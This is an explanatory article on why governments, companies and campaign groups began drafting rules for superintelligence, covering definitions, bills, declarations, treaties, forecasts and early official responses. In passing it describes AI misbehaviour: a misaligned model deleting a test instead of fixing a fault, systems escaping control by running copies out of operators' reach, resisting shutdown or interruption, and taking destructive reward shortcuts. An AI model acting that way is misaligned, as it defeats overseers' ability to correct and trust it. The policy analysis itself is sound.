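# Why governments and international bodies began drafting rules for superintelligence before it exists

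## What superintelligence means and what kinds of rules are being written

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed the best human minds in almost every intellectual field. Official documents began to mention it in 2016. By early December 2026, legislators, heads of government, AI companies and campaign groups had drafted bills, declarations, pledges and treaty texts about it, or about existing models that might lead to it. They disagree about how near it is and do not all define it the same way.

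### The basic terms

Most writers start from the definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in practically every field that matters. Breadth matters as much as skill, so the definition excludes a chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else. A single system would qualify if it outdid the best physicists at physics, the best trial lawyers in court, and the best people in nearly every other field.

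In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) added the condition that the machine must also be able to bring about revolutionary technological and economic advances far faster than people are used to. They pictured cheap machines that could replace almost all human labor, including scientific research. They took this as an assumption, without arguing that it was likely, and asked what good policy would look like if it held.

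Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower level of capability than superintelligence, at which AI matches people across most intellectual tasks. One AGI system could do the work of an accountant, a translator and a software engineer about as well as competent people in those jobs. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), written by leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI".

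A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 and no longer is, so a rule for frontier models applies to different products each year.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. For example, a programmer who asks a model to repair a faulty program wants the fault fixed, but a misaligned model might delete the test that exposed the fault. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system, for instance because copies of it are running on computers its operators cannot reach.

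Recursive self-improvement is when AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. A model might find a cheaper way to train its successor, and the successor might then find a better one. Bostrom and colleagues thought early versions of superintelligence could quickly build more advanced ones this way, a process known as an "intelligence explosion". If they are right, lawmakers could have little time to act between the arrival of AGI and that of superintelligence.

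### Where AI stands in December 2026

The best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they now produce major research results. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Developers differ on how much AI already speeds up its own development. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Yet in a late November interview its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief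 credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned that superintelligence is coming soon. He finds it hard to imagine that humanity could keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

### Why the definition matters in law

A legal definition determines who must obey a rule and who faces a penalty, so a ban on superintelligence covers only what its drafters define as superintelligence. If they set the threshold too low, the ban covers products already on sale. Prosecutors also cannot prove a violation if the definition depends on a comparison that nobody can measure.

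Current definitions of superintelligence differ widely. OpenAI's 2023 definition sets the threshold somewhere above AGI. A bill before the US Congress would set it at about the level of AGI, with systems that match people across a broad range of tasks. The US executive branch has set a lower threshold than either. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The order's definition, which Giella quotes, is the one federal law already uses for AI. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set, which includes an email spam filter.

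A week before Trump signed the order, *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) described the plan as an attempt to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art". The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy papers but not the wording of statutes, so it did not change any company's legal duties. Those duties may still change, because Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported.

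Other officeholders refused the change. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat in Congress, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for models that come close to superintelligence in the older sense. Federal agencies have used the new term inconsistently. The State Department's page about Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the AI supply chain, describes the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then, by Giella's count, uses "AI" four times further down. In US federal documents since September 2026, "Super Intelligence" usually means AI of any kind, while "superintelligence" elsewhere keeps roughly the sense that Bostrom gave it.

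### The kinds of text, from weakest to strongest

Bostrom and colleagues counted both the acts of states and the norms set by companies, investors and nonprofits as governance. That broad definition fits this subject because people outside any legislature wrote many of the texts. Most of the texts are guidelines with no legal force, though a few are binding rules that a court or regulator can enforce.

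The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the campaign group Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Nobody can enforce an open letter, so it can have an effect only if people with power adopt its ideas. Within months, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted the letter in the findings of a draft bill to halt the construction of AI data centers. Campaigners also put its two conditions, almost word for word, into the "No Superintelligence Race" clause of Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*.

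Company commitments are enforced only through reputation. When Trump signed the renaming order, he also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. A company that broke it would face embarrassment and perhaps calls for legislation. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

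An intergovernmental declaration carries the authority of states but no legal force. On November 9, leaders of nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl, together with nine companies. The United States and China did not sign. The signatories repeatedly use the word "commit", but they created no court or penalty to enforce their commitments. If a company failed to meet them, a national authority could act against it only under that country's own laws.

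A technical standard describes a practice in enough detail for an auditor to check it. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organization manages its AI systems. Adopting it is voluntary, but a buyer can make certification a condition of a contract, and an auditor can refuse or withdraw the certificate. A standard gains legal force only when a statute or regulator relies on it. The Paris signatories want common technical standards to support a shared framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks.

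Rules can carry penalties once they are enacted as statutes. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can sue developers that do not comply.

A treaty binds the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, has each party carry out its duties through domestic law and provides for a conference of the parties to follow progress. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but does not mention superintelligence. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, published a draft treaty on superintelligence in 2025, but no state has signed it. Treaties rank highest among these rules because a government cannot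 drop one as easily as a policy. But a treaty reaches companies only through national law, so a company may still have more to fear from a US state attorney general.

US executive orders are hard to place in this ordering because their force depends on whom they address. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives federal departments 60 days to carry out tasks on the secure deployment of frontier models. The departments must comply, but the order only encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before a release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days.

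### Texts that name superintelligence and texts that regulate frontier models

For what follows, a text's subject matters more than its legal force. Some texts address superintelligence by name, including statements by campaign groups and *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar discussed above. OpenAI has also written about it by name twice, in 2023 and on November 30, 2026. In the second text, *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarizes the plan as an agreement among AI laboratories, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

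Governments have mostly written about frontier models rather than superintelligence, and they discuss the same danger as loss of control. In Paris the signatories listed "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control", and the developers among them promised mechanisms to shut models down, even during training and internal use. Seven weeks earlier, twenty-two leaders and ministers had written in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. They never used the word superintelligence. Earlier texts such as the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, the companies' Seoul commitments of 2024 and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 belong in the same group.

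Headlines can hide the difference. Three days after the leaders' call appeared, Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute described world leaders at the United Nations as calling "to rein in superintelligence race". That is a fair reading of what worried some of them, but it does not describe what they had signed.

Rules for frontier models can apply now because regulators can already identify those models, either by the number of calculations used to train them (a compute threshold) or by testing what they can do (a capability threshold). Most of these rules call for testing, disclosure and reporting, but set no point at which development must stop. A ban on superintelligence does set such a point, but someone has to recognize that developers are approaching it before they reach it. The September call comes closest to combining the two approaches. Its signatories want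 UN members to explore an international institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders argued for treating superintelligence separately from weaker models. They wanted models below a significant capability threshold to be exempt from licenses and audits, and warned that applying similar standards to much weaker technology would distract from superintelligence. By November 2026 the company had addressed both subjects, signing the Paris text on frontier models and publishing its essay on limits to superintelligence three weeks later.

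The table lists the main texts by date. A text counts as binding if a state has taken on a legal duty under it, or if a court or regulator can enforce it.

| Date | Text | Author | Names superintelligence? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter for a six-month pause | Future of Life Institute and signatories | No; systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | No |
| May 2023 | *Governance of superintelligence* | OpenAI | Yes | No |
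| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the European Union | No; frontier AI | No |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | AI companies | No; frontier AI | No |
| 2024 | AI Act | European Union | No; general-purpose models, among other systems | Yes |
| September 2024 | Framework Convention on AI | Council of Europe | No; AI in general | Yes, for states that ratify it |
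| September 2025 | SB 53 | State of California | No; frontier models | Yes |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Future of Life Institute and signatories | Yes | No |
| 2025 | Draft treaty on superintelligence | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Yes | No; no state has signed |
| 2026 | *Say No To Reckless AI* | Campaign groups | Yes | No |
| June 2026 | Executive order on AI innovation and security | President Trump | No; frontier models | On federal agencies only |
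| September 3, 2026 (announced) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | Yes | No; a bill, not yet law |
| September 21, 2026 | *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* | 22 leaders and ministers | No; frontier models | No |
| September 29, 2026 | Executive order on "Super Intelligence" | President Trump | As a new name for all AI | On federal agencies only |
| September 29, 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | President Trump and six companies | In its title, as a name for AI | No |
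| November 9, 2026 | Paris Declaration | Nine countries and nine companies | No; frontier models | No |
| November 30, 2026 | *People must remain in control of the future* | OpenAI | Yes | No |

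## The argument for writing rules early and the argument for waiting

The case for writing rules before superintelligence exists rests on four premises: the harm could be irreversible, the warning could be short, institutions take years to build, and businesses resist rules more strongly once they have invested. A critic can accept some of these and reject others.

### The premises for acting early

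Governments usually regulate a technology after it has done some damage. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson (2016), a professor of environmental law, gives the example of industrial countries, which put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean them up. Parson counts such cases as successes only if nature is "sufficiently forgiving", meaning the damage doesn't set off a sudden or irreversible collapse.

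Supporters of early rules doubt that regulators would get a second try with superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) calls building it a "momentous and irreversible decision" that humanity should make only once it has the science and governance to do so safely. He thinks people could not control a system far faster and more sophisticated than they are. Bostrom and colleagues make the weaker claim that the risk of outcomes as bad as human extinction is plausibly not very small. They add that everyone would bear this risk, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI.

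The worry that superintelligence could arrive with little warning goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". In his 2014 book, Bostrom asked how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take. Governments could respond along the way if it took decades, but if it took days they would have only the rules and institutions they had already built.

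Good's argument does not establish how fast AI would improve. Each improvement could be harder to find than the last, and an AI doing research would still need chips, electricity and time to run experiments. But some people who build these systems now share the worry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that the world has no tools for deliberately slowing development across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools so that a slowdown would be possible, but they did not ask for the slowdown itself.

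Treaties take years even when governments agree on the danger. In November 1959 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the spread of nuclear weapons, proposed by Ireland. In December 1961 it called unanimously for an international agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force on March 5, 1970, more than ten years after the first resolution. France and China tested their first bombs in the meantime. The negotiators had the evidence of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and nobody negotiating over superintelligence has anything comparable.

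The European Union's AI Act took about half as long. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, four years and three months after the proposal. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months into that process, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission's draft had not specifically addressed.

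Delay also gives a rule's opponents time to organize. Parson observes that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while its harms tend to come later and affect everyone. By the time regulators understand the harm, businesses depend on the technology and will fight to keep it. Aguirre put annual investment in AI at hundreds of billions of dollars in early 2025.

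Technical progress could also make AI development harder to control. Training a frontier model now takes a vast number of specialized chips and a lot of electricity, and only a handful of companies make the chips. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a ban today could leave ordinary people alone because officials would need to watch only large computing sites. It adds that in ten years, if research on chips and algorithms continues, someone might be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop.

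The argument for starting before the danger is evident depends on only two of these premises, that the harm would be irreversible and that the warning might be shorter than the time it takes to build an institution. If people could repair the harm, governments could wait and correct their mistakes. They could also wait if the warning were sure to be long enough. Resistance from businesses is another reason not to wait, even when there is plenty of warning.

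### Collingridge's dilemma

Early action helps only if early rules can be good ones. David Collingridge, of Aston University in England, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why they often are not. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, in a passage quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). Once a technology's effects are visible, it is part of the economy and hard to change. His example was the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee the air pollution it would cause.

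Parson thinks decades of experience refute the extreme form of the dilemma, which implies that no society can ever control a technology well. He argues that a regulator needs knowledge of a risk and the power to act on it, and that plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. For example, engineers could not confidently calculate the odds of a nuclear meltdown, but designers could build in several layers of backup because there were few nuclear plants, competent organizations ran them, and almost nobody opposed strict safety rules.

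Parson's closest parallel to superintelligence is recombinant DNA. In the early 1970s biologists disagreed about whether modified organisms might escape and spread catastrophically. They suspended the research while experts assessed the risk, then resumed it under stricter laboratory rules. The pause was possible because public agencies controlled much of the funding and the researchers were a small, close-knit community. Parson concedes that the absence of a disaster does not prove the assessment was sound, since the biologists may have taken a dangerous step and been lucky.

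Frontier AI shares some of those features, since few organizations can afford to train the largest models. But private investors pay for most of the work, so a government cannot stop it by withholding grants. Parson put AI among the hard cases, technologies so loosely defined that one name covers activities with very different risks. For such cases he recommends imposing controls before the facts are known, erring on the side of too much control, and making the rules easy to tighten or loosen later.

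### Criteria for judging early rules

Bostrom and colleagues tried to describe good policy for superintelligence without first settling which political values are correct. They started from whatever a person already values and asked in which direction the prospect of superintelligence should shift that person's policy views. Someone might oppose a guaranteed income today, for example, because it would cost too much. If the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of it would give everyone $40,000 a year, and the same person might well support the idea. This method produced twelve criteria in four groups.

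| Group | Criterion | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Expeditious progress | Safe superintelligence eventually, and useful AI products soon |
| Efficiency | AI safety | Techniques that make the system behave as intended, and conditions that encourage caution |
| Efficiency | Conditional stabilization | Drastic controls in time, if nothing less would prevent a catastrophe |
| Efficiency | Non-turbulence | Political systems that stay stable and adapt |
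| Allocation | Universal benefit | A share of the gains for everyone exposed to the risk |
| Allocation | Epsilon-magnanimity | Money for widely acceptable goals once they cost only a minute fraction of total resources |
| Allocation | Continuity | No needless concentration or upheaval of wealth and power |
| Population | Mind crime prevention | No mistreatment of digital minds that can feel |
| Population | Population policy | Coordinated decisions about creating new beings, so that copied minds do not exhaust resources or swamp elections |
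| Process | First-principles thinking, wisdom, technical understanding | Decision-makers who can reason afresh and who understand the technology |
| Process | Speed and decisiveness | Fast decisions with worldwide effect, or AI progress slow enough for slower institutions |
| Process | Adaptability | Laws and norms that can change with circumstances |

Some of the criteria conflict. A legislator who wants useful products soon will resist delays that a cautious colleague demands. Conditional stabilization is the most contentious, because Bostrom and colleagues accept that it might require intensive global surveillance or a single authority over the world. They also see danger in both haste and delay, because legislators might rush through badly designed rules or pass well-designed ones that soon become outdated.

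A conventional treaty does poorly by these criteria. Bostrom and colleagues want governments to be able to make global arrangements much faster than states normally negotiate and ratify treaties. That is a reason to build the capacity for quick decisions early, even if the detailed rules come later.

### What a five-year delay costs

A simple calculation shows how much the starting date matters. Suppose superintelligence has the same chance *p* of arriving in each year, and an institution to govern it takes *n* years to build. The chance that it stays away for one year is 1 − *p*, and for *n* years in a row it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that it arrives before the institution is ready is therefore:

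1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose the institution takes eight years to create, roughly the time from the 1961 UN resolution to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the chance of superintelligence arriving in any given year is 5%. If work starts now, there is a 34% chance that superintelligence comes first. If work starts in five years, *n* becomes 13 and the chance rises to 49%. The probabilities in the table are illustrations, not forecasts.

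| Yearly chance of arrival | Arrival comes first if work starts now | If work starts in five years | Added by the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 6% | 2 points |
| 2% | 15% | 23% | 8 points |
| 5% | 34% | 49% | 15 points |
| 25% | 90% | 98% | 8 points |

Starting early helps most when the yearly chance of superintelligence arriving is moderate, and the gain peaks at about 18 percentage points when that chance is around 9%. If arrival is very unlikely, a delay does little harm. If it is very likely within a few years, an eight-year project will probably finish too late even if it starts now, and only measures governments can put in place within months would help.

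The formula assumes the yearly chance is constant, but an intelligence explosion would raise it and an enforced slowdown would lower it. It also treats a finished institution as fully effective and an unfinished one as useless, and leaves out anything legislators might learn by waiting.

Above all, the calculation leaves out the harm that bad rules could do. Let *H* be the harm that a finished institution would prevent, and *C* the losses from starting five years early, including the damage from rules that turn out to be wrong. Starting now is worthwhile only if *C* is below 15% of *H* at a yearly chance of 5%, or below about 2.4% of *H* at 0.5%. Someone who counts extinction in *H* will accept almost any *C*, while someone who expects superintelligence to cause only ordinary, repairable harm may find even a modest *C* too high.

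### When experts expect it to arrive

Expert forecasts imply yearly chances of machines outperforming people at every task that differ by more than a factor of ten. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reported a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A survey of 738 researchers a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060. To get the 2047 date, AI Impacts fitted a probability curve to each of 1,714 answers and averaged the curves.

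The answer depended heavily on the wording of the question. When the survey asked about automating every human occupation, the 50% date was 2116, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2778 researchers*. That is 69 years later than the date for machines outperforming people at every task, even though such machines could presumably do every job. The gap suggests that many researchers did not have a settled view. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, and adds that researchers who are optimistic about their field may be overrepresented.

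The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. Alpöge and Claude proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in 2026.

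One early result cannot show that a 60% forecast was wrong, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored many forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most had been too slow. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. That record covers short-term capabilities, so it does not establish that the leaders are right about superintelligence.

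The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported the panel's AGI forecasts from April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as they do. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree it existed before 2100. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by their 25% gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, or a little under 2% a year. At that rate, the loss from a five-year delay in the example above would be about eight points.

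Other forecasters expect much faster progress. The AI Futures Project, a research group, forecasts when AI might take over AI development. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish forecaster, moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now thought that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a level of ability close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

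Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from Lifland and colleagues' model had given such an AI-driven speed-up less than a 4% chance by November. They published quickly, warned of possible errors, and could not firmly explain why the model had missed the speed-up. By November 19, the defense press was covering the prospect of superintelligence. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported experts' view that it might arrive as soon as 2027.

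These forecasts deserve to be taken seriously, but they rely heavily on one company's acceleration, and in October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its own. Confident predictions in this field have also failed before. In 1965, I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century, according to the entry on him at Boys Who Cried AI, a website that records failed predictions.

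Forecasts that superintelligence will arrive soon support only some kinds of early rules. If Lifland and colleagues are right, a treaty negotiated at the pace of the 1960s would come too late, and governments would have to rely on emergency powers, existing agencies and agreements among a few companies. Treaties and new international bodies make more sense if the panel's dates are right, because there would be time to complete them.

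### The case for waiting

The most basic objection is that legislators who don't understand a technology will write the wrong definitions into law. The White House similarly concluded in 2016 that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little impact on current policy. Parson, who favors early controls, writes that legislators who tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research drew their boundaries so clumsily that researchers easily worked around them. A law against superintelligence could fail in the same way if it relied on a measure of capability that developers later abandoned.

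Parson proposes letting technically competent agencies revise the rules, including the definitions, as knowledge improves. Governments can also begin with work that depends less on definitions, such as hiring experts and collecting incident reports. But an agency that can redefine what the law covers holds power that normally belongs to elected legislators, as Parson admits, and it can weaken a rule as easily as strengthen it. Treaties are even harder to adapt, and the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, have never amended it.

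Other critics suspect that early rules would protect the companies already in the lead. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology firms were stoking fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. Safety rules can entrench the leaders. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states.

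Some proposals would deliberately restrict competition. An article republished by UNU-MERIT, a research institute in the Netherlands, considered whether governments should make it harder to enter a race to superintelligence, since fewer rivals would mean less pressure to cut corners. Its author and the economist Nicola Dimitri concluded that cost already kept out all but the strongest teams. They preferred to reduce the reward for winning, for example by having governments buy a second-best system or tax the winner based on its system's safety.

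The usual reply to Ng is to exempt smaller developers, as OpenAI's leaders proposed in 2023. An exemption spares a startup the cost of licenses and audits while its models are weak. But it does not help a startup that wants to overtake the leading companies, because a limit on the most capable models would stop it just as it caught up. The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* cannot settle the suspicion either, since the signatories work for the companies that would benefit.

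In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell raised a different objection in reply to the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause. They argued that talk of powerful future minds draws attention away from what companies already do, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency and on holding those companies to account.

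Defenders of early rules can answer that some measures help with both current problems and superintelligence. Incident reports and outside testing, for example, can expose a discriminatory product as well as a model that resists shutdown. But the overlap is partial. A ban on superintelligence would not help underpaid workers who label training data, and Bostrom and colleagues expected the problems of superintelligence to differ in many respects from nearer-term ones. Legislators have to divide limited time between the two sets of problems.

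Finally, restraint could delay benefits that save lives. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and other opponents of restraint add that it would let a rival country take the lead. Bostrom and colleagues also take the harm of delay seriously, noting that medicine from a safe superintelligence might greatly extend human life, which gives people who care about their own survival a reason to want it soon. Nuclear power shows that fear can be a misleading guide to harm. By the estimates Parson cites, radiation from Chernobyl will eventually cause about 4,000 early deaths, while pollution from US coal plants caused 13,200 deaths in 2010.

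Aguirre replies that people can have most of the benefits without the danger. He would restrict only systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and would encourage powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. This is the best answer to Andreessen, because it would leave most medical and scientific software unrestricted. But the model that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis was general-purpose, and Alpöge said it far outpaced him near the end. If the most valuable research comes from systems with all three properties, a limit strict enough to prevent superintelligence would also stop some of the work people most want from AI.

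## First official responses, 2016 to 2022

Most officials who considered superintelligence before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 chose to wait before making rules for it. They accepted that machines might one day surpass people, but their rules and recommendations mainly covered privacy, liability and the safety of existing products.

### How the idea reached governments

Officials learned about superintelligence from a small circle of academics and nonprofits. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and his 2014 book gave politicians a standard account of the subject. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. Tallinn also helped found the Future of Life Institute in 2014. It held conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California,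 in 2017, where these academics met researchers from the leading AI companies.

Concerns about superintelligence reached governments through public consultations, expert panels and sympathetic legislators. In 2016 the White House held a series of workshops on AI, including one on safety and control, and asked the public for written comments, of which it received 161. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) submitted a comment and later published extracts from others in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

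Bostrom's institute asked for research rather than rules. It proposed four topics:

- how to keep a system behaving as intended when people can check only a little of its work
- how to remove a system's incentive to resist people who interrupt it
- how to prevent a system from earning its reward through a destructive shortcut
- how to infer what people want when they do not state it and do not always act rationally

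Other respondents urged the White House not to take superintelligence seriously. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, wrote that most AI researchers doubted Bostrom's account. Even so, it wanted the government to fund safety engineering, and to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them. The US Chamber of Commerce argued that people who fear rogue AI assume that machines can become sentient. That misses Bostrom's argument, because a machine could pursue a harmful goal without feeling anything. But the aircraft maker Boeing submitted one of the most worried responses, which described AGI as having "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

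### The White House report of October 2016

In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a committee of federal officials on the White House's National Science and Technology Council judged that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the concerns were justified. The committee thought the best way to prepare was to address the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and to fund research on the longer term.

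This argument is better than a flat dismissal because it lets a government act without first settling who is right. But it works only if there is plenty of time. A government that expected superintelligence within five years would want to know who was training the most powerful systems and how to stop them, and privacy rules would not help with either.

The officials' cover letter called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed people's general intelligence in the next 20 years, or before late 2036. But the report, in a passage that MIRI quotes, also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave human-level AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040. The two estimates are compatible only if the researchers placed most of that probability in the last few years before 2040. The committee considered such surveys highly uncertain and pointed to a long record of overoptimistic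 predictions. In 1957, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years.

President Barack Obama expressed a similar view when *Wired* asked him about Bostrom's book. He thought general AI was still a reasonably long way off and had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. He also saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general AI was approaching, so that a later generation could "figure it out". The White House had asked researchers what such benchmarks might be. Some expected a single system to handle a growing range of loosely defined tasks, and gave the example of a robot that could clean a house as well as a person. Large language models later developed in roughly this way, but in writing and programming.

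Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016) that the officials had played down AI. They had noted that many people compared its promise to that of mobile computing. Hibbard thought the right comparison was with the origin of life and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew this and did not want to alarm the public.

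The report's recommendations to federal agencies were not binding. The White House published it alongside a plan for federal AI research, three months before Obama left office.

### The European Parliament's recital on AI and human intellect

Members of the European Parliament came closer to issuing an official warning, but then removed most of it. In 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, drafted a resolution on robots for the legal affairs committee. One of its recitals (opening clauses that give the reasons for a text) warned that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". If people did not prepare, this could threaten their ability to control what they had made, and perhaps "to ensure the survival of the species".

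That October, members of the European Parliament proposed conflicting amendments to the recital. Three liberals, including Kaja Kallas, later prime minister of Estonia, wanted to delete it. Axel Voss, a German conservative, wanted to keep the prediction and cut everything about control and survival. Angel Dzhambazki of Bulgaria wanted to keep the warning but replace "prepared for" with "closely monitored". Delvaux offered to change "a few decades" to "a long-term perspective".

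The committee in effect combined Voss's cut with Delvaux's change of date. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (January 2017) kept the possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity" but omitted the reason to worry about it. The full Parliament adopted that wording on February 16, by more than three votes to one.

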